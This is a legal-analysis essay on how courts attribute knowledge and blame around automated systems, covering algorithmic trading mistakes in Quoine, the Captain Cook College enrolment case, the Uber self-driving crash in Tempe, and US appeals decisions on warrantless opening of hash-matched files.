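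The common-law defence would have failed whatever Boonen knew. The majority thought the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a term of their contracts with B2C2. It saw no mistake about the price, which the programs had set exactly as designed. The majority's findings about Boonen's knowledge and conduct mattered more to the defence in equity, because the majority left open whether equity also covers mistakes of this kind.

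### What a trader would have concluded

Lord Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He agreed that the customers were not mistaken about a term of the contract, but he thought equity could set aside a contract that resulted from a sufficiently fundamental mistake. He objected that the majority's approach left out the state of the market at the time of the trade. When people trade face to face, someone who hears an absurd price can tell it is an error because he knows what the market is doing. Boonen could not compare the price with the market when he wrote the program the year before.

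Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", therefore considered what a human trader would have concluded on seeing the trades and their circumstances. He thought anyone would have recognised a fundamental error at once, and that Boonen's email was good evidence of this because Boonen had reached that conclusion as soon as he looked. The majority took the email as evidence only of what Boonen thought after the contracts existed. Mance considered it unjust for B2C2 to keep the bargain when it had suffered no detriment and no outsider had yet acquired a relevant interest.

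The two tests would give different results for someone who could have checked but did not. Suppose Boonen had been at his desk that night with the order book one click away, but had not opened it. The majority would consider what he learned up to the moment of the contract. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, a law firm's note on the case, points out that the trial judge had considered only the period when the program was written. The longer period covers a programmer who discovers the problem and leaves the program running to profit from it. But for the time after programming, the majority referred to knowledge "actually acquired", and Boonen would have acquired none. A company that wants to keep such bargains therefore has some reason not to watch its software.

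Mance's approach removes that incentive. The court asks what Boonen would have thought if he had looked at the order book, so B2C2 gains nothing from his not looking. However, the approach covers only glaring errors. A price 250 times the market rate is clearly wrong, whereas a transfer with a fraud score of 91 may be genuine. Mance was also deciding whether B2C2 could keep a windfall, not whether Boonen deserved blame. Punishing a reviewer for what she would have concluded from a screen she never saw would be a much bigger step.

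The majority's reasoning may not extend to a system with a human reviewer, because it relied on both sides having agreed to trade without any human involvement. If a bank assigns someone to approve each transfer, a court can ask in the ordinary way what that reviewer knew when she approved it. The programmer's knowledge would probably still matter for the steps the reviewer could not see.

### Software that nobody programmed in detail

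The Singapore Court of Appeal described a deterministic program as one that always produces the same output from the same input and cannot develop its own responses to new conditions. The second feature matters more to the majority's argument. Developers can set up a trained neural network to give the same output for the same input every time, but they did not write the rule that connects the two and often cannot say what it is. Someone who works backwards from the network's output will reach the training data and the training method, but may not find anyone who considered what the system should do in an empty market.

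The majority limited its test to deterministic algorithms. The trial judge, in a passage that Mance quotes, expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Neither the trial judge nor the majority decided whose knowledge would count for such a system.

Even for simple software, looking only at what the programmer knew may be too narrow. Low and Mik called it unrealistic to attribute knowledge of a future mistake to a past programmer. The majority's answer was that the programmer only needs to have had a type of mistake in mind. That deals with the problem of timing, but someone else in the company may also have the relevant knowledge. The trial judge thought that the knowledge that matters with a kitchen blender is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on, but that with trading software it is the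 programmer's, because the programmer made it work in the way it did. In a large company, however, one person may write the program while others adjust its settings, decide where to use it and read the complaints.

Boonen was a director of B2C2, wrote the program and was one of the two people who monitored it. A bank that buys its fraud software from a supplier does not employ the programmer, and agency law would not ordinarily impute the programmer's knowledge to the bank. But the majority mentioned "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer, which gives a court some room to consider what the bank's own staff knew.

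### Two safeguards at Captain Cook College

In the Australian case, the relevant person was a manager. *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (High Court of Australia, 2024) concerned Captain Cook College, which sold online diplomas for up to 20,000 Australian dollars. The government paid the fees, and the student owed it that amount plus 20%, repayable through the tax system once the student earned enough. The debt for each unit arose at a "census date" two weeks after the unit began unless the student had withdrawn by then, so the college could earn money from people who never studied.

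Captain Cook College recruited most of its students through sales agents, who earned commission when a student passed a census date. Some agents misled people about the debt or signed up people who could not do the course, for example because they had no computer. The college had two safeguards. Staff phoned applicants about two days after they applied, when the agent was no longer with them, to check that they understood the debt and could study. Staff also withdrew students before the first census date if they had not engaged online and nobody could reach them.

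Agents complained that enrolment was "convoluted and difficult" and sent students elsewhere, so enrolments fell. On 7 September 2015 the college began letting agents make the phone call themselves while with the applicant, and it stopped withdrawing students it could not reach. A later analysis of its records compared the periods before and after the change.

| | 1 November 2014 to 6 September 2015 | 7 September to 18 December 2015 |
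|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first census date | 806 | 6,032 |
| Share of those with no log-in to the learning system | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Fees claimed for those with no log-in (Australian dollars) | 2.0 million | 46.1 million |

The High Court upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably, in breach of Australian consumer law. The college had argued that it only increased a risk and never intended its agents to misbehave. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot said the law did not require that intention. They added that the college knew misconduct and unsuitable enrolments were an ordinary part of its business, not just a risk.

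### What Blake Wills had to know

Blake Wills was chief operating officer of the college's parent company and, from November 2015 to January 2016, also the college's acting chief executive. Australian law allows a court to penalise anyone "knowingly concerned" in a breach of this kind. Wills argued that he could be liable only if he knew the college's conduct was against conscience. The High Court of Australia disagreed, holding that he had to know only the facts, because "unconscionable" is a legal judgement about those facts.

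Gageler and Jagot illustrated this with an earlier case about a truck with defective brakes. To be liable as an accessory, the man who got his employee to drive the truck had to know that the brakes were defective, but not that the law would describe driving it as dangerous to the public. In that case the court accepted wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, but held that neither negligence nor recklessness was enough.

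Justice Gordon, in separate reasons, set out four facts that the court below had identified as making the college's conduct unconscionable:

- The college knew of the risks that agents would misbehave and that people would enrol who were unsuitable or did not understand what they were agreeing to.
- The college knew that the phone calls and withdrawals were important safeguards for these people.
- The college made the changes to reverse its falling enrolments and revenue, knowing that they increased the risk.
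- The college knew, or should have known, that the immediate result would be many more such enrolments.

The court below accepted that Wills knew the first, third and fourth facts by 7 September 2015, but thought he did not sufficiently appreciate the importance of the safeguards until he became acting chief executive in November. The High Court moved that date to 7 September, mainly because of an audit of another online campus, which a company called Sero ran for the college. Sero did not withdraw students it could not reach, and about 85% of its students who passed their census date had never opened the learning system. Wills heard about these findings at least three times between December 2014 and February 2015, so he already knew what had happened without such safeguards.

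Wills did not have to know how many unsuitable people would enrol. The trial judge was not satisfied that he knew why so many of the college's own students were leaving before the census date, but this did not help him. Nobody had to prove that he knew about a particular student, because the statute covers a "system of conduct" even if nobody identifies an individual victim. Wills chose not to give evidence, which made it easier for the courts to infer what he knew from meetings and emails. The parent company was liable through him.

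### Knowing the error rate and knowing of an error

Wills knew that a process was likely to produce many wrongful enrolments, which was enough for the Australian court, but the Singapore court did not find it enough that Boonen knew a trade at his fallback price might result from somebody's error. The outcomes differed partly because Wills had an audit showing a serious problem, whereas Boonen was thinking about an event he considered unlikely. The two legal rules also required knowledge of different things. The Australian court was judging a system, so Wills had to know facts about it, while the Singapore court had to decide whether thirteen particular contracts were valid.

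In an Australian case that Gageler and Jagot discuss, a man named Lucas passed on false figures for a business's turnover. The breach consisted of making those false statements, so he was not liable as an accessory, because he did not know they were false. Gageler and Jagot also approved a later decision that, short of wilful blindness, it is not enough to know other facts from which one could have worked out that a statement was false. Even if Lucas had known that one in five of the firm's accounts contained errors, he would not have known that these figures were wrong.

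Suppose the bank's managers know that three in ten transfers scoring above 90 are fraudulent. They move the score to a second screen so that reviewers will approve transfers faster. If frauds occur independently, the probability that twenty such transfers are all genuine is $0.7^{20}$, or less than one in a thousand. The managers know only that any single transfer has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, but they can be almost certain that reviewers who approve everything will let frauds through. Under a law like the Australian one, a court could rely on that near-certainty to find the managers knowingly concerned in an unconscionable system. A customer who had to prove that the bank knew her own transfer was fraudulent would still fail.

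Someone who knows a system's error rate can conclude that each individual case is an error only if the rate is 100%. The majority's test in the Singapore case comes close to requiring this, because the programmer must have known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would *ever* accept the offer. On a literal reading, the test would not be met if one acceptance in fifty came from a trader who understood the price and wanted the ether anyway. The Sero audit would also fall short of this standard, because about 15% of the students who passed their census date had opened the learning system.

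### Whether a system reveals its owner's intentions

Elise Bant, a legal scholar, has proposed that a company reveals its intentions through the systems it adopts and operates, which she calls systems intentionality. A court can infer what the company meant to do from how its processes work, without finding an employee who had that intention. Gordon relied on this idea in the High Court of Australia. She wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, and that a system can imply knowledge. For example, a business model that makes money only by exploiting vulnerable customers implies knowledge that such customers exist. She listed possible evidence, including staff scripts, pay criteria, audit results and the default settings of automated programs.

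Gordon inferred from the college's changes that it intended more unwitting and unsuitable students to pass the census date. The changes could restore the agents' commissions only by letting students stay enrolled when the safeguards would have stopped them. Gageler and Jagot reached the same result without mentioning Bant. They accepted a real difference between intending agents to mislead people and intending to earn more money in a business where agents do so, but thought the college had taken advantage of its students either way. Gordon's judgment therefore supports Bant's idea, but a judge could find against the college without relying on it.

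The idea is useful for automated systems because it relies on design choices that a court can examine. Unlike Diamantis's extended corporate mind, it also applies to a score that nobody uses, because a court could still ask why the bank put the score on a second screen.

The same design can serve different purposes. Boonen's fallback price would keep a program running in an empty market, but it would also suit someone hoping to profit from another trader's mistake. Nobody could tell from the price alone which he intended, and the trial judge relied on his evidence about why he had chosen it. The college's intentions were easier to infer because it had changed a working system. In August 2015, before the change, its corporate services manager had written to the chief executive stressing the importance of rigorous checks and of withdrawing students whom staff could not reach.

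The layout would be weak evidence of what the bank intended if the bank had always shown the score on a second screen. It would be much stronger evidence if the bank had moved the score there because reviewers who saw it were rejecting too many transfers.

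## The Uber crash in Tempe: the car detected the pedestrian and the operator was prosecuted

Rafaela Vasquez had no part in designing the system she supervised, unlike Boonen, who wrote the program that made the disputed trades, and Wills, who oversaw the college's changes. On the night of 18 March 2018, she sat in the driver's seat of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the automated driving system was about to hit something. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. Arizona prosecuted Vasquez but not Uber.

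### The last six seconds

The timeline below follows *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a US federal agency that investigates accidents but does not decide who is legally at fault. Its investigators combined the car's data with in-car video of Vasquez.

| Seconds before impact | What the system held | What the system showed the operator | What the operator was doing |
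|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Route and car's movement, on a tablet | Looking down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving | No change | Looking down |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, not moving | No change | Looking down |
| 3.9 | A vehicle, travelling along the next lane | No change | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No change | Looking down |
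| 2.6 | A bicycle, not moving | No change | Looking down |
| 2.5 | A bicycle, travelling along the next lane | No change | Looking down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it | No change | Looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path; emergency, and a one-second delay on braking begins | No change | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Collision still imminent; plan to slow down gradually | First audible alert | Looking at the road |
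| 0.02 | Operator has taken control | No change | Turning the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from what objects of that kind usually do. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually continues along it. But each time the software relabeled an object, it stopped using the earlier positions. Herzberg's label kept changing, so the software repeatedly treated her as an object with no history. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

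The system had measurements of someone crossing the road, but it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It is therefore misleading to say that the car knew for 5.6 seconds that it was going to hit a pedestrian. The measurements seem to have been good enough to identify her as one. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later ran the sensor data through software from September 2018. Uber reported that the newer version identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it.

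Even after the system detected the emergency, it neither braked nor sounded an alert, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay out of concern that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not notify her that the delay had begun. After the delay, the system would brake hard if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In an emergency like this one, the operator would therefore hear the alert only once the system's braking could no longer prevent the crash.

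The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph with full braking, so the warning was useless even to an attentive operator.

The Volvo's factory-fitted safety systems could have warned Vasquez much earlier, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. In the simulation, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact. Automatic braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and reduced the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three.

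### The charge and the plea

Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that her attention was on the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. A television show had been streaming on her account throughout the trip, and while the car was moving on public roads she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone.

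The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family (Htin, *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*). In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided not to charge the company, finding no basis for criminal liability. A grand jury indicted Vasquez in 2020 for negligent homicide, which carried a minimum of one year in prison (ABC15, *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR,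 *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence becomes a misdemeanour if she completes the probation.

### A duty to watch the road

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". It may have seemed that way to her, since she looked up only about a second before the impact, but failing to notice the danger was no defence to either charge. Under Arizona's criminal code, a person commits negligent homicide if they cause a death by failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that failure is a gross deviation from reasonable care.

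Endangerment requires recklessness, so the defendant must have been aware of a risk. The obvious risk here was riding through a city at 45 mph in a test car without watching the road, and Vasquez could be aware of that without knowing that Herzberg was there.

Neither offence required treating Vasquez as knowing what the sensors had detected. The case against Vasquez would have been much the same if the car had stored no data about Herzberg. Nor would 5.6 seconds of radar data have made Vasquez guilty if Herzberg had been hidden behind a parked lorry until the last second. The data mattered as evidence of where Herzberg was, which investigators combined with tests of lighting and sight lines at the site to work out what someone looking through the windscreen would have seen.

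Uber's procedures told operators to monitor the road, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and intervene to avoid collisions. Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and forbids them to watch television while driving. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no trial court had to decide how these duties apply to someone supervising an automated car.

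The duty to watch made sense because Herzberg was visible without the system's help. The bank's reviewer, by contrast, cannot discover a risk score by examining the transfer more closely, and she has no way to learn it if the system never displays it.

A prosecution of Uber would have raised the separate question of what the company knew about its system. Uber trained its operators to deal with people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, but the software did not allow for them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Supervisors still rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew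 of each car from two to one.

In the Captain Cook College case, the High Court of Australia found Wills liable because he knew how a system was likely to harm people, not because he knew about a particular victim. Uber's managers knew similar facts. But the Australian case concerned civil penalties under consumer law, and a prosecutor would have had to meet the stricter requirements of a homicide charge.

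### The moral crumple zone

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who explained it in a 2019 article after circulating an earlier version in 2016. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation, even though the operator had little control over the technology.

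One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. A faulty device, which Air France was already replacing on other aircraft, caused the autopilot to disconnect, and the pilots then made a series of fatal errors. Elish observed that people mostly blamed the pilots and treated the mechanical fault as an afterthought.

The idea only partly fits Vasquez. She had no control over the changing labels, the delay on braking, the late alert or the decision to switch off Volvo's systems. But she controlled where she looked, and she could have taken over at any time by braking or steering.

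Htin calls the operator a "liability sponge" who took the blame for failures in the automation's design. That is a fair description of the criminal case, in which she was the only defendant, but it overstates how much she shielded Uber. The company settled with the family, lost its permission to test in Arizona and closed its Tempe operation. The NTSB also directed many of its findings at Uber.

### Blame after a handover

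Elish's argument relies on case histories. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (*Arizona State Law Journal*), Avery objects that this evidence is anecdotal and does little to explain why people with nothing at stake, such as jurors, would blame the operator. He reports experiments on how people assign fault after a machine hands control to a human.

In the first experiment, Avery recruited thirty Americans eligible for jury service. Each read sixteen accident reports in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over before the accident. The reports differed in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was, and how long after the handover the accident happened. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault.

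The average rating was 12.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.01 to 18.05. The average for each of the sixteen reports was below 28, although many reports suggested that the AI and its process were to blame. Two more groups of thirty read the same reports, with the top of the scale changed to either the AI's developers or the company that created the AI. Both groups still put most of the fault on the driver.

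Avery found the same tendency, which he calls "fumble bias", in a second set of experiments about a racially biased bail decision made with the help of an algorithm. But when one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally. They also blamed a party more if they thought it capable of acting morally. In a final study, teaching people about the difficulties of handovers seemed to correct some of the bias.

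Avery explains the pattern with earlier research on how moral judgements influence judgements about causes. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, only administrative assistants are allowed to take pens from a receptionist's desk, but an assistant and a professor each take one, leaving none for an important message. Participants tended to say that the professor, not the assistant, had caused the shortage. If people think that a machine cannot do anything morally wrong, they may similarly attribute an accident to the human working with it.

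Thirty people is a small sample, but the effect was very large. It is harder to decide how much blame would have been fair. Some reports described drivers who had been in control for thirty minutes or more when they crashed, and it is reasonable to blame such a driver more than the AI. The introduction also told participants that the AI had been proven in testing. An average of 12.53 therefore does not by itself prove bias. The comparison with human handovers is better evidence, because people divided the blame differently when a human handed over control.

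The experiments do not match Vasquez's situation exactly. Avery describes the Tempe crash as a last-second handover, but Vasquez was supposed to be watching throughout the trip, not waiting for the system to call her. The findings may still matter to cases like hers, even those that never reach a jury. Avery points out that lawyers' expectations about jurors influence settlement offers. They presumably influence plea bargains too, since an operator who expects jurors to blame her has more reason to accept a deal.

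### Whether she could have done the job

There are strong reasons to hold Vasquez responsible that do not depend on any bias. Uber paid her to watch the road and trained her for at least three weeks. The training included exercises with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, some crossing where they should not. Uber forbade phone use while operating a car and could dismiss operators for it. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired.

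She also had enough time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Two seconds is probably a low estimate. The car was 243 feet from the point of impact when it came out of a curve and Herzberg entered a typical driver's field of view. At the braking rate that police measured, it could stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet, so the driver would have had about 2.7 seconds before needing to brake.

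The main reply is that people are bad at supervising automation. The NTSB cites research showing that operators become complacent when they do it, and that they are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Htin argues that the brain disengages from passive monitoring and looks for stimulation, so a regulator that requires such monitoring is requiring something people cannot reliably do. On this view, the job itself led Vasquez to watch a television show.

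But the operator's account began streaming at 9.16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip cannot explain why she started. Complacency may have built up over her earlier trips, and the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Still, choosing to play a show during a shift is different from losing concentration while trying to pay attention. The research is a better argument for also holding Uber responsible than for excusing her. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again and installed cameras that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

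The job was also harder than ordinary driving, because an operator had to judge whether the car would deal with a hazard by itself. Uber expected operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, but the tablet did not show an object's classification or predicted path. Someone who saw Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact could not have known that the system had classified her as a vehicle and expected her to stay in the next lane. The car was also starting to slow for a planned right turn, which could have looked like a response to her. This does not help Vasquez, who was looking down, but it would be a serious defence for an operator who saw Herzberg, waited for the car to brake and took over too late.

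## United States v. Wilson: files a machine matched and no employee opened

No human had seen the Uber car's measurements of Elaine Herzberg before the crash. But when an internet company's software finds an illegal image in a customer's account, an employee has often already seen the same image in someone else's account. American appeals courts disagree about whether having seen that image counts as having seen the customer's copy. In criminal cases, the answer can determine whether police needed a warrant to open the file.

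### How software recognises a file

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash value. The same file always produces the same code, and changing even one pixel of an image will almost certainly produce a different code. Nobody can reconstruct the image from its code. MD5, a widely used hash function, produces codes of 32 characters with 16 possible values each, which allows about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ codes. Two different files can share a code, but this is extremely unlikely to happen by accident.

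Judge Berzon's opinion in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) describes how Google uses such codes to find images of child sexual abuse. Trained employees look at a suspicious image and decide whether it appears to be illegal. If it does, they assign it to one of four categories, based on the child's stage of development and the type of conduct, and Google adds the image's code to a list. The company does not seem to keep the image itself. Its software then calculates the codes of files that customers upload and compares them with the list.

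American law does not require Google to search for this material. But once a company has "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence, it must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports on to police. Sometimes a Google employee opens a matched file before the report is sent, and sometimes the software sends the report by itself. There were 18.4 million such reports in 2018, so opening every file would be an enormous task. The court in Wilson's case did not have to decide whether an unopened match gives Google actual knowledge, but the answer could matter where an alert starts a reporting deadline.

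### What police may repeat without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant before they open someone's private papers or files. It restricts only the government. Under the private search rule, if a private person has already searched a parcel and hands it to the police, officers may repeat that search without a warrant but may not go further.

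The Supreme Court worked out the rule in two cases about parcels. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a shipment of films went to the wrong address. The recipient read the explicit descriptions on the boxes, held a film up to the light but couldn't make anything out, and called the FBI. Agents then watched a film on a projector. The Court held that they had exceeded the private search, because the recipient had read the descriptions but not watched the films.

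In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel and found bags of white powder inside a tube. They put everything back and called federal drug agents, who took the bags out again. The Court allowed this because there was a "virtual certainty" that the agents would find nothing else of significance. The agents also tested the powder, which the FedEx employees had not done. The Court allowed the test on the separate ground that it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

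### Luke Wilson's four attachments

In June 2015 Google's software matched four images that Luke Wilson had attached to emails and reported them to the Center with the label "A1", the category for a sexual act involving a prepubescent child. Nobody at Google or the Center opened them. An officer in San Diego opened them without a warrant, following his unit's procedure at the time. He described the images in detail when he applied for a warrant to search Wilson's email account, and evidence from the account led to a search of Wilson's home. The trial court convicted Wilson of possessing and distributing child pornography and sentenced him to 11 years in prison. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the officer should have obtained a warrant before opening the attachments, and it set aside the conviction.

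The government argued that the officer had only confirmed "what Google employees already knew and could say". Berzon replied that no identified employee could say what the images showed. Google had kept only codes and labels, and the evidence did not show who had classified the original images. The label gave the officer only the child's general age and the general nature of the act, much as the boxes in *Walter* described the films. When he opened the attachments, he learned what each picture showed and confirmed that it was illegal. He needed those details for the warrant.

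The government also claimed that Google's scan was equivalent to viewing the images in full colour. Berzon disagreed because the scan had produced only a category. A picture can also show faces, a room and other people, and no human had seen any of that in Wilson's files.

Berzon held that an employee's earlier look at another copy could not help the government, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal. She imagined that the parcel in *Walter* had reached someone who had already seen another copy of the film and who told the police that it was obscene. The police would still have needed a warrant to watch the copy in the parcel. Similarly, an employee's look at a stranger's file did not reduce Wilson's privacy in his own, even if the two files were identical, which the government had not proved.

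This last argument does not depend on how reliable the matching is. Berzon thought reliability mattered to whether the police could get a warrant, not whether they needed one.

### Courts that rely on the match

Two other appeals courts had already reached the opposite result. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit considered files that Microsoft's software had matched. It compared the detective who opened them to the agents who tested the powder in *Jacobsen*, since he merely confirmed what the match had indicated. The opinion, which Lawfare excerpts, quotes an earlier ruling that matching identifies these images with "almost absolute certainty". Berzon convincingly objects that the test in *Jacobsen* could show only whether the powder was cocaine, whereas opening an image reveals everything in it.

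The Sixth Circuit avoided that comparison in *United States v. Miller* (2020) and asked whether the matching was reliable enough. The court thought it was up to William Miller to challenge its reliability, and he never had. Berzon would have required the government to prove that the matching was reliable.

The fullest defence of this position is Judge Newsom's opinion for the Eleventh Circuit in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). Google had found four illegal files in Richard Brillhart's accounts. Employees confirmed three by looking at them, and software matched the fourth. Katrina Lee, a Florida police officer, understood from Google's report that a person had previously reviewed a file with the same code as the fourth, and she opened the fourth without a warrant. Newsom held that this was lawful because, in his view, the software had only saved one person from having to confirm what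 another had already concluded.

Newsom rejected the comparison with the film boxes in *Walter* because software calculates a hash value from the file itself, whereas a label only describes what is inside. He overstated the point when he wrote that the hash value "is the content", since an officer who has only the hash value cannot tell whether a picture shows one child or three. But his argument does not depend on that claim, because if the match proves that two files are identical, whatever the employee correctly concluded about one is also true of the other.

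Newsom and Berzon also disagree about how to measure a search. Newsom mainly considers which files a private search covered, while Berzon also considers how much anyone learned about them. Under Newsom's approach, it does not matter that Lee saw more detail than Google's report contained.

### Courts that still require a warrant

By July 2026 the appeals courts were split three to three. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit joined the Ninth in an opinion by Judge Raggi. In its report on Ryan Maher, Google answered "No" when asked whether it had viewed the entire contents of his file, and explained that "historically a person had reviewed" a file with a matching code. Raggi held that the police had gone beyond Google's search, because Google had learned only that two codes matched, while the police learned exactly what the image showed. Like Berzon, she held that Maher's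 rights in his own file were not affected by the fact that an employee had once viewed someone else's. But she accepted that the match might well have justified a warrant.

The Fourth Circuit agreed in March 2026 in *United States v. Lowers* (Thacker, 2026), comparing a digital file to a sealed envelope, which police generally cannot open without a warrant however strongly they suspect what is inside. Google had matched all 156 files in Nico Lowers's account, and an employee had opened 31. A detective then opened at least three of the others. Google's report separated the files its employee had viewed from the unopened ones, so the court could tell that the detective was the first person to see those three.

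In another case, the defendant, Srogi, argued that too little evidence showed the companies had reviewed his files before reporting them. The Second Circuit (2024) still allowed the warrantless search of the files in one Facebook report, citing *Maher*. The private search rule can therefore apply even in a court that requires human review, but the parties may have to argue about whether that review took place.

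Defendants who win this argument can still lose the case. Maher's conviction stood because the police reasonably believed they did not need a warrant. Lowers's conviction stood because the evidence against him came to light months later, after several intervening events. Wilson succeeded partly because the government did not contest the trial judge's view that no exception would make the evidence admissible. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025) reports a case in which a federal trial court refused to excuse the investigators on good-faith grounds.

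### The first employee's mistakes

To support his claim that matching is nearly perfect, Newsom cites two estimates of the chance that two different sets of data share a code. One guide for judges puts it at less than one in a billion, and a state agency's manual puts it at about one in nine quintillion. Both figures concern only whether two files are identical, not whether the employee judged the first file correctly.

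If employees wrongly classify one image in a thousand as illegal, and customers upload copies of these images as often as copies of the others, about one matched file in a thousand will be lawful, however accurate the matching is. The mistakes will also come in clusters. If 5,000 customers have a copy of one misjudged image, the software will wrongly report all of them. Checking the codes again would not reveal the error, but opening one of the copies might.

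Thacker found no evidence in Lowers's case of how accurate Google's employees were, or of how often its software matched files that were not identical. The trial judge had called the software "exceedingly reliable", but based that on findings in other courts' cases. Google said the software identified "exact or very similar" images. In Brillhart's case, by contrast, witnesses had testified that files with the same code were the same file, and nobody contradicted them.

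### What a match would mean for a bank

These decisions concern which files police may open, not who is liable for failing to notice something. But they directly address whether a past human judgement can carry over when a machine matches files, and their reasoning is useful to other organisations that do this matching.

Suppose Ben examines a scanned passport in March and records that it is a forgery. In August the bank's software flags an identical scan in an application for a new account. Ana approves the application without opening the scan or the alert. On Newsom's reasoning, Ben's judgement also applies to the August copy. But Ben does not know that the new applicant submitted it, because only the software has matched the two scans. Imputation therefore gives the bank Ben's knowledge that the scan is forged, but not knowledge that this application contains it. On Berzon's reasoning,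 nobody at the bank has looked at the applicant's scan.

If Ana had read an alert saying that a colleague had judged an identical file to be forged, she would have been in much the same position as Lee was before Lee opened Brillhart's file. Even without seeing the scan, she would have had very good reason to believe it was forged. Since she did not read the alert, she has no actual knowledge of the forgery, whichever appeals court is right about the Fourth Amendment.

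The argument also works only when the judgement depends on the file alone. A forged passport scan is still forged when it turns up in another application. But if Ben approved a payment in March because it matched a genuine invoice, his approval is poor evidence that an August payment to the same account is genuine.

### Inexact matches and AI classifiers

Google uses a different tool to search videos. As Judge Pan explained in *United States v. Johnson* (2026), it can flag a video if any part matches known material, even if the rest is innocent or someone has slightly altered the original. If a long family video contains a few seconds of matched footage, an employee may have seen only those seconds. Police who watched the whole video could not be virtually certain that they would find nothing else of significance.

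Judge Pan, writing for the D.C. Circuit, knew of no court that had applied the private search rule to an inexact match, and her court declined to do so. It assumed that the detective had needed a warrant when he first opened Stephen Johnson's files. It still upheld the conviction, because the detective had relied in good faith on a magistrate judge's later advice that he did not need a warrant.

An AI classifier estimates whether a file is illegal from patterns it learned in training, so it can flag an image that no employee has seen. No earlier human judgement about that image exists to carry over, because people judged only the training examples. None of the appeals court decisions discussed here involved such a system. Newsom's reasoning does not cover it, because he relied on an employee having reviewed the same image. He expressly left open whether a private search needs any human involvement.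 In the process he described, an employee looks at a suspicious image if its code is not on Google's list.

Judge Randolph, concurring in the result in Johnson's case, thought it irrelevant that no human had viewed the files. He compared Google's algorithms to the sniffer dogs that police use to find drugs in closed containers. The comparison suits a classifier better than hash matching, since a dog can react to a parcel that nobody has opened. But a dog's reaction is a reason to search the parcel, and Thacker held that even a very good reason does not normally let police open a closed container without a warrant. Randolph did not need to answer that objection, because he thought Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy after Google had told him that it would monitor his account and report what it found.

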